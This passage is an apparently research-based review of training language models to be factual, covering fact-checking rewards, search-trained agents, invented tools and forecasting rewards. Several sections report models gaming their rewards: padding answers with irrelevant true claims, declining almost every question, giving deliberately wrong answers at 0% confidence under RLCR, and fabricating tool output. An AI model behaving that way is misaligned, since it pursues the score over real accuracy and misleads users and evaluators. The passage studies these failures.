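| All three, but declining earns −1 | 1.0% | 78.7% | 20.3% |

In the published result, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. The model got about five questions right before and after, so nearly all of the change came from refusing questions it had previously answered wrongly. Checking the facts in the reasoning contributed little. On a Chinese version of the test, the model gave more wrong answers with this check in the reward (58.3%) than without it (41.0%).

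### One false claim and the score is zero

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) dropped partial credit. Their program retrieves passages from web pages saved for each prompt, and a language model compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 0 if the model finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. A claim that the passages don't mention doesn't lower the reward, whereas VeriScore would count it as unsupported.

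"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also scores 1. Declining can therefore never score worse than answering, which reverses the incentive of the ordinary binary reward. A penalty for moving away from the original model preserves that model's correct answers. When the penalty was too weak, the trained model learned to write very short, uninformative replies.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a test of general chat in which a language model compares answers.

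| Training | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward produced the fewest errors with almost no loss in chat quality. The VeriScore version apparently lacked a relevance term, which would explain its poor chat score. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10%, so they partly selected for models that kept their general skills.

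After training, the model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the published rates imply that right answers fell from about 20% to 18% while wrong ones fell from 71% to 27%. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was the same as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

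### Five methods on one model

These results are hard to compare because each team chose its own models, tests and judges. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They tested FLAME, KnowRL and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. The fourth, FactAlign, trains on whole answers and single sentences that a fact-checker has marked as good or bad. The fifth, FAITH, estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes that estimate into the prompt, and uses it in the reward.

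They first repeated each method in its original setting. None reproduced completely.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography score, gain over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Combined precision and recall | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
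| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | Precision on questions judged known | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points. The retrained version lacked some of the original data, which may explain why it failed.

KnowRL's accuracy rose only because the measure leaves out refusals. The released model declined 93% of 500 questions, up from 10%, and its right answers fell from nine to two. In four of Amatya and colleagues' own training runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of questions, as one would expect from a reward with a two-thirds threshold. In a run that started with supervised fine-tuning and used a lower learning rate, it declined only about 0.2%.

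They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all five methods and tested every version on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, 495 biographies and 253 other factual prompts. The short-answer results were:

| Training | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
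| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 10.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 45.4% | 11.1% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 47.3% | 12.4% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 40.1% | 36.8% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 80.1% | 2.9% |

No method significantly improved accuracy on either test. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by about 25 points with FAITH and about 18 with FactGRPO, although FactGRPO's drop came from declining to answer more often, and it gave fewer wrong answers. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO gave about 2 more right answers and 38 more wrong answers per hundred questions.

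Two gains on long answers were significant, both after the researchers excluded irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision on biographies was 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model, but its biographies had shrunk from 274 words to 3 and contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO's combined score on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but the gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23. When they checked claims against Wikipedia instead of the web, however, FactGRPO's precision was significantly higher than the untrained model's.

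Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When prompted about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one version produced a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. The precision part of its reward was 0.93. The other methods that produced long answers padded them at least as often, in up to 46% of biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 7 points for the untrained model and 4 for FactGRPO, and on the other prompts by 13 and 15 points respectively. The reward favours padding, but these figures are weak evidence that the training increased it.

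The fact-checker also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. As a reward, it would discourage many true claims, probably including obscure ones that are hard to find with a search engine.

### The reward and the training method

KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH train *on-policy*, scoring new answers from the model as it changes. FLAME and FactAlign train *offline*, on answers collected beforehand. Amatya and colleagues found that neither group did significantly better than the untrained model, and concluded that the choice of reward matters more than whether training is on-policy or offline.

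Four of the methods begin with supervised fine-tuning, and this imitation stage did most of the damage. After it, TruthfulQA accuracy was 16.5% for FAITH and 23.6% for FactGRPO. FactGRPO already attempted most SimpleQA questions, and FAITH wrote three-word biographies because it had learned to imitate the short reference answers in quiz data. The later training with a fact-checker had little effect, changing accuracy on the short questions by no more than 0.7 points.

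A later stage with so little effect can't show whether on-policy or offline training works better. The original experiments offer more evidence, but they disagree. With precision alone as the reward, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues got a precision of 67.8% from DPO and 69.7% from GRPO, and changing the reward had a much larger effect on the win rate. Chen, Asai and colleagues found GRPO far better than DPO when both used VeriScore, with 40.6% of claims unsupported under GRPO and 53.4% under DPO.

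### Longer training and other models

The reproduction is a weak test of what these methods can do at full scale. Amatya and colleagues trained small adapters, which add a limited number of adjustable values to a frozen model, and trained each version only once. FactGRPO got 400 training steps, about 11% of the original. FLAME's supervised stage used answers from Llama 2 70B instead of the model's own, which removes the feature that mattered most in the original experiment. The five methods did not include the all-or-nothing reward.

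Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between their papers and their released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by the time of writing. They supplied missing training data and confirmed that a configuration file had been lost.

Other teams have tested two of the rewards as baselines for their own methods. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, report these changes in VeriScore, in points, averaged over five sets of prompts:

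| Model | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward | SFT with fact-checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.7 | −0.9 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.5 | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.7 | +1.0 | +5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.4 | +6.6 | +10.3 |

The Llama result suggests that both rewards can help, and that the reproduction's flat results may partly reflect its short training. The Qwen results are harder to reconcile with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues. If a model keeps its supported claims and drops most of its errors, its VeriScore should rise clearly.

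The last column shows results for Luo and colleagues' own method, which uses the fact-checker to write training examples. The model answers a question, VeriScore checks each step of its reasoning, and a program marks the step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps, and the model learns to imitate both the marks and the rewritten answer. Like the fine-tuning on checked "Yes" and "No" labels, this method trains the model to imitate text that records the outcome of a check. It did better than either reward on every model, though Luo and colleagues also ran the baselines.

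None of the fact-checking rewards depends on how sure the model sounds about each claim. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) tried to add this dependence by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct state its confidence in every claim. A single reward for accuracy and calibration led the model to state high confidence everywhere, so they trained calibration first and then rewarded true claims without changing the confidence scores. The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. On general factual prompts, confidence separated true claims from false ones better than before, with AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.67. But on biographies, AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.68 and calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19.

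## Does training with search and tools make answers more reliable?

Developers can let a model search for evidence before it answers, instead of relying only on a fact-checker to search afterward. The model then doesn't have to remember somebody's birthday, but it has to decide whether to look it up, write a useful query, judge which results to trust and claim no more than they support.

### From copied searches to rewarded ones

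OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) learned to search mainly by imitation. People researched questions in a simple text browser, and OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to copy their searches and answers. A reward model based on human comparisons then helped select the better answers. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) learned from human preferences to support its answers with word-for-word quotes, and it could decline to answer when unsure. Raters could check whether a quote supported an answer more easily than they could check whether the quoted page was right.

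Later systems such as Toolformer and Self-RAG used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach a model when and how to search. According to *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), such methods often depend on high-quality demonstrations, which are hard to produce in large numbers. Goldberg's mismatch problem also applies here, because people look up what they don't know themselves, and their demonstrations don't show a model what it needs to look up.

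In early 2025, several teams stopped using demonstrations and rewarded the final answer instead. *ReSearch* (2025) used GRPO to train models to search, without giving them example reasoning to imitate. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained *Search-R1*, probably the best-known system of this kind, with both GRPO and an older algorithm called PPO.

### One training episode

Suppose the question is "Where is Benedict located?", which PaLM 2-S could not answer from memory. An episode of Search-R1's training would go like this:

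1. The model receives the question, with instructions to reason, search as often as it likes, and put its final answer between two markers.
2. It writes some reasoning and then a query, such as "Benedict town", between another pair of markers.
3. A program detects the query, pauses the model, runs the search and pastes the top results into the text. Several American towns are called Benedict, so the results may describe the wrong one.
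4. The model continues from there. It can search again, up to a limit, or answer.
5. The program compares the answer with the reference, "Hubbard County". An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
6. The training algorithm makes the model's words more or less likely, depending on the reward. It skips the pasted search results, because the model didn't write them.

The reward is still binary, so a guess scores at least as well as "I don't know". It also doesn't depend on whether the search results support the answer. A model that finds nothing useful but correctly guesses "Hubbard County" gets 1, while one that accurately reports an outdated page gets 0.

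Searching also carries no penalty. If the model's probability of being right is m from memory and s after a search, it scores higher on average by searching whenever s is larger than m. If each search loses it k points, searching raises its average score only when s − m is larger than k, so the model has to consider what it already knows. A method called MASH penalises excessive searching in this way, and its developers found that this also teaches a model to abstain.

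### How much the training adds

Across seven sets of factual questions, Jin and colleagues report average relative improvements of 41% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20% for one with 3 billion, compared with methods that supply search results to a model without training it to search.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated the benefit of having a search engine from the benefit of training. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without search, with search and instructions for using it, and after training with the Search-R1 method. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 34.3% with search and 43.1% after training, so about two thirds of the gain came from access to the search engine. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts, accuracy rose from 18.7% to 22.4% with search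 and 27.4% after training, so more than half of the gain came from training.

The quality of the source mattered even more. These models searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With that copy, the trained model answered 34.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Switching to live web search raised its score to 76.2% without further training.

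None of these comparisons is between reinforcement learning and imitation. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a different tool-use problem, in which a model picks the right tool but fills in its fields in the wrong language. For example, a Spanish speaker orders food and the model sends the order in English. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation method, fixed much of this problem and did about as well as reinforcement learning, sometimes better. Reinforcement learning added small gains, mostly on tools absent from the training data and in preserving general reasoning ability.

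In that task, the same demonstration is right for every model, because the order should be in Spanish whatever the model knows. But whether a model should search for a birthday depends on what that model knows, so the result is weak evidence that imitation would do equally well at teaching models when to search.

### Confidence after a search

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to check once found. Models also report how confident they are, and those that could browse had higher calibration errors than those that couldn't. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese test modelled on it, found the same trend. DeepSeek-R1's calibration error was 59% when it answered directly and 65% when it could search.

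A higher calibration error can result from higher confidence or lower accuracy. To isolate confidence, Xuan and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions. They did the same for mathematics problems, where the tool was a Python interpreter.

| Average confidence in wrong answers | No tool | Tool, with instructions | Tool, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
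| Natural Questions (search) | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (code) | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and training increased this effect. Running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest the tools differ because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search engine returns results even when none are relevant. The model may then become more confident simply because it has searched.

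This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the subject could account for some of the difference. The result also comes from a single small model, which was already badly overconfident without tools.

A user of this model would still get fewer confident errors with search. On Natural Questions, wrong answers fell from 84.5% to 56.9% of the total. The calibration error over all questions probably also fell, from about 0.7 to 0.53, because accuracy rose much more than confidence. But the remaining errors are harder to spot because the model states them with 95% confidence.

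This model's confidence depended little on its evidence. On SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy and calibration error imply an average confidence of about 96% with the old copy of Wikipedia and 97% with live search, although it was right more than twice as often with live search. A newer model, Qwen3-4B, adjusted its confidence much better. Its implied confidence was about 71% with the old copy, where it got 42% right, and 99% with live search, where it got 85% right.

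### Rewarding honest confidence in a search model

Xuan and colleagues then tried to repair the overconfidence with rewards like RLCR, which subtracts the Brier score from the reward for a right answer and equals 2qc − q², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Their alternatives add a separate reward for being right:

reward = a × c + b × (2qc − q²)

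RLCR has a = 0 and b = 1. Giving the Brier score a weight of one third makes a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. The researchers' own design, MSCR, has a = 1 if its two weights are equal. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on SimpleQA Verified, with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia:

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1's reward | 40.7% | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 24.4% | 0.05 | 0.94 |
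| Brier score weighted by one third | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| MSCR | 40.9% | 0.15 | 0.84 |

RLCR had by far the best calibration but lost 16 percentage points of accuracy. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. The model can avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. An honest attempt scores higher on average, but only slightly when it is unlikely to succeed. An attempt with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.01 under RLCR and 0.07 when the Brier score has a weight of one third, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under both.

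The RLCR model may still suit some users better. Its Brier score of 0.053 means that at most about 6% of its answers were wrong and given with more than 90% confidence. A product that showed "I don't know" instead of low-confidence answers would give users fewer right answers but very few confident errors. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model lost almost no accuracy on HotpotQA, so the accuracy loss depends on the task and the model.

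### Real sources that don't support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their sources accurately in longer answers, which short questions don't show. It used 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Except in programming, the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge looked for the source, read its full text where possible, and decided whether it existed and supported the claim.

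For programming, the judge looked for invented packages, imports and functions, and counted a whole response as hallucinated if it contained any. These are the hallucination rates for two leading models of early 2026:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| With search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
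| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| With search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced both averages substantially. It made the rate two or three points worse for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and for Opus 4.5 on programming, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

A claim can fail because its reference is wrong or invented, or because the reference is real but doesn't support it. For the research questions, we can separate the two by subtracting the published rate of bad references from the total:

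| Model | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28% | 47% |
| With search | 6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| With search | 7% | 23% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models. But GPT-5.2-thinking attached unsupported claims to real sources about as often with search as without it. A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists would miss these errors. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the test only uses questions whose answers don't change over time.

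Part of the difference between the models may come from their choice of sources. GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers, while Claude cited far more encyclopedic sources. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so a model could cite a paper from only its title or a short extract.

These rates measure whether the cited sources support the claims, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. Citing sources from memory is also a severe test. The judge makes mistakes too. In a check of about 120 claims, its decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 88% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

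Longer conversations made the problem worse when models had to cite sources. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers, because the model's input includes its own earlier answers. In programming, the problem became less frequent in later turns, probably because the questions became narrower.

### Tools that don't exist

A model that uses tools can also invent one it doesn't have. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 296 tools, each paired with a request that a model could fulfil only with that tool, such as asking for the current time in a certain village. In one version of the test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that it couldn't help. Another language model counted the cases where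 the tested model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks with GRPO, once with a written reasoning step before each action and once without:

| Training | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
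| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The model trained with reasoning became better at using real tools, including on a separate test, where its score rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. It became only slightly worse at following instructions. But when the right tool was missing, it almost always acted as if the tool were available, and sometimes made up the tool's output.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning in general. Their comparison leaves room for doubt because the model trained without reasoning also learned much less about the task. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, without further training, raised the rate only from 4.1% to 5.4% when the model had no tool, but from 36.2% to 56.8% when it had an irrelevant one.

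The reward may explain more of the increase. Invented tools also became more common when the researchers trained the model only on school mathematics. Song, Shi and Zhao found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that training on solvable mathematics problems makes models less willing to say "I don't know", and saying "I have no tool for this" is a similar abstention. Imitation can have the same effect. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's text invented a tool in 74.3% of the cases where it had none.

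Instructions not to invent tools helped only a little. Direct preference optimization (DPO) helped more but made the model substantially worse at its tasks. Song, Shi and Zhao's remedy might transfer. Developers could add training tasks in which a tool is missing and reward the model for pointing this out.

### Whether memory still matters

Some people argue that it no longer matters much how often models make errors when answering from memory, because developers train them to search and most users can let them search. The evidence supports this for short questions with well-documented answers. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the test's answers are probably wrong. In biographies, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 3.7% for the same model without browsing and 1.0% with it.

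Skeptics point out that a model has to notice a gap in its knowledge before it will search. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions, without search, about artworks and research papers that were either obscure or invented. The models declined to answer more often when the subject was invented. They tended to guess when it was real but obscure, perhaps because they had seen traces of it in training. A model that guesses in such cases may also fail to search when it can, leaving the user with an answer from memory.

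Developers could avoid this by making the model search every time, but that would be slower and more expensive. Even then, the model would need some knowledge of its own to tell which Benedict a page describes, or to recognise that a page is wrong. For users with good search tools, it has become less important that a model remembers many facts, but it still matters how well the model recognises what it doesn't know, because that determines when it searches and whether it admits that the search found nothing.

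## What do models learn when the reward is what later happened in the world?

Forecasting is the cleanest test of learning from consequences because no text contains the answer when the question is asked. A model can't find the winner of next month's election by searching or learn it by imitating text, so it has to weigh the evidence and state a probability. The forecast can later be judged against what happened, however convincing it sounded.

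### From question to reward

Waiting for events to happen would make training very slow. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can instead use events that have already happened, but only after the model's training text ends, so the model still has to predict them.

An example from Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, shows the steps:

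1. The question is whether the Trump administration will announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026.
2. The model receives summaries of news articles published by 15 January 2026.
3. It reasons about them and states a probability p.
4. A separate system, which doesn't see the forecast, reads later articles and records the outcome y as 1 (yes) or 0 (no).
5. The reward is −(p − y)², the negative Brier score, or the log score, which is log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't.

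Both rewards are proper scoring rules, and the log score is the negative of the log loss that worked well in supervised fine-tuning on checked labels. But here the model has to reason before it answers. Good examples of such reasoning are scarce, and reinforcement learning can train the reasoning from the outcome alone.

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who always states the share of events that happen does better. If that share is 28.5%, the Brier score is 0.285 × 0.715, or about 0.20.

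### Forecasts before and after training

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. In a second experiment they added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested the models from that experiment on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, with news headlines in the prompt:

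| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training with ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, produced combined forecasts that were significantly more accurate than those of o1, probably a much larger model. But the training closed only about 40% of the gap between the starting model and the market.

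In simulated trading, the ReMax model made a profit of $52 on bets costing $433, almost entirely on questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. Even the untrained model made a profit when it had to bet on every question. The models may have had information that the market price didn't reflect, but they would also have profited if later news had leaked into the prompts.

Two later studies by the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, used fewer questions. The first two rows below come from *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from their comparison of scoring rules. Metaculus is a forecasting website.

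| Model and reward | Training questions | Test questions | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, log score | 5,120 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, log score | 5,120 | 500 generated from news | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, log score | 7,076 | 965 generated from news | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Brier score | 7,076 | 965 generated from news | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |

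Qwen3-235B, a model seven times larger than Qwen3-32B, had Brier scores of 0.211 and 0.226 on the first two tests without this training.

Part of the gain may come from learning that most proposed events don't happen. Qwen3-32B started out hardly better than a forecaster who always says 50%. In the GPT-OSS test set, only 28.5% of the events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the starting model. Their ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones improved less. AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.741 with the log score and to 0.751 with the Brier score. Rescaling the original model's probabilities might produce some of the same improvement. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for comparing the two approaches with matched data, models and computing power.

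Other results suggest that training does more than teach the base rate. The forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions and described the results in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. On Metaculus's scale, always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always stating the previous tournament's base rate, 18.8%, would have scored 22.3. The model scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 afterwards, slightly above the best general models in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro. When Mantic trained the model without its research summaries and forecasting tools, the gain was only about 3 points.

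Mantic's system also beat most professional forecasters in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. It used an off-the-shelf model without outcome training, so the result doesn't show how much that training improves forecasts.

In the experiments so far, the model was given its evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to search for it. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events, most of them at several dates before the outcome. Many questions had more than two options, so they added up the squared errors over all options, which makes their Brier scores higher than the ones above. On 230 later events, the score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 after training, and accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Equal probabilities for every option would have scored 0.771, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624.

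The crowd still forecast better than the model after training. The crowd's probability for the actual outcome was about 2.1 times the model's before training and about 1.5 times after, as a geometric mean.

Ye and colleagues looked for the source of the gain by having the original and trained versions of the model swap the articles they had found. When both versions read the same articles, the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 better. When either version read the articles found by the trained version instead of those found by the original, its score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from stating better probabilities, and a smaller part came from finding better evidence.

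### Questions without a list of options

Chandak and colleagues trained models on questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The models had to name a person and state their confidence, just as they would for a question about a past event. A language model wrote the questions from about 248,000 news articles, and 52,183 questions remained after filtering.

The researchers compared three rewards for Qwen3-8B. Rewarding only correct answers led to such poor calibration that the model would have scored better by always stating 0% confidence. With the second reward, RLCR, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

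The third reward added another point for a correct answer, which cut "Unknown" answers to about 4% and gave the best accuracy. The extra point raises the expected reward for an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right from 0.01 to 0.11. Chandak and colleagues regard the "Unknown" answers as a failure to explore. That view makes sense for forecasting, where an unlikely guess can be useful, but a user who asks for someone's birthday may prefer "Unknown".

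On 302 test questions, the final model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size, and higher accuracy than Qwen3-235B. The method did less well when Ye and colleagues applied it to GLM-4.5-Air. It improved the Brier score on one benchmark but worsened it on the other, from 0.731 to 0.765.

### How GRPO can push forecasts to extremes

Even with a proper scoring rule, the training algorithm can undermine the incentive to report honest probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traced this problem to the step in GRPO that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

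Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Half the forecasts in a group are 70%, the other half are 90%, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, without division | Advantage of 90%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
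| Average | | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the exaggerated forecast has a negative average advantage, because its occasional large losses outweigh its frequent small gains. The division makes every gain and loss the same size, so training favors whichever forecast scores higher more often. The 90% forecast does so seven times out of ten. By the same arithmetic, a 99% forecast would be favored over a 90% one.

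The general case works similarly. Write σ₁ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ for the standard deviation if it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec showed that in large groups, the division gives the two outcomes weights of approximately 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀. If the forecasts cluster tightly around a probability p̂, the ratio of σ₁ to σ₀ is about (1 − p̂) to p̂, for both the Brier score and the log score. Training then pulls the forecasts towards a probability with these odds:

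target odds = true odds × p̂/(1 − p̂)

If the true chance is 70% and the model forecasts 70%, the target odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or 5.4, which is a probability of 84%. Once the model forecasts 84%, the target rises to 93%. It keeps rising until the model reaches the highest probability it can output. For events with a chance below 50%, the forecasts fall towards zero instead.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random chance of a "yes". They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing one gene in real biology experiments would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in a cell. Both tests used the log score.

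| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUROC | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, standard GRPO's forecasts ended up at 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for the rest. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three algorithms because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. AUROC fell because events with a 55% chance and events with a 95% chance got the same forecast. In the gene experiment, the researchers evaluated standard GRPO late in training, after its validation score had started to fall, so the table doesn't show its best result.

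The same problem appeared in forecasts of real events. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of the forecasts from a model trained with standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a model trained without the division. One forecast gave exactly zero probability to Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press conference. Removing the division led to some answers that contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, which the researchers reduced by penalizing such text.

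Ye and colleagues found that the division significantly worsened the Brier and log scores, while accuracy stayed about the same. They also proved that with more than two options, the division can flatten the probabilities or shift them from one option to another instead of causing overconfidence, although in their own runs it made the forecasts too extreme.

### Leaks, delays and luck

Forecasting results are only meaningful if the model can't see the outcome in advance, and there are several ways it might:

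- **The model's training text.** Qwen3 has no official cutoff date, so Chandak and colleagues tested it only on events after its release.
- **Search results.** Websites update old articles, and search engines rank pages partly by what later became important. Chandak and colleagues therefore used a fixed news archive and only articles from at least a month before the answer was due.
- **The question itself.** Over 40% of the questions selected by Chandak and colleagues' software initially contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse.
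- **The choice of questions.** A question about whether something will happen by December can only resolve in June if it has already happened, so a set of questions resolved early contains too many "yes" answers. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues limited their test to questions whose original closing date had passed.

Models show little ability to predict events without leaked answers or news. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models by giving them only the text of Polymarket questions. On events after each model's training cutoff, four Claude models beat the base rate by only 0.02 to 0.03 in Brier score, one Qwen model matched it, and a smaller Qwen model did worse.

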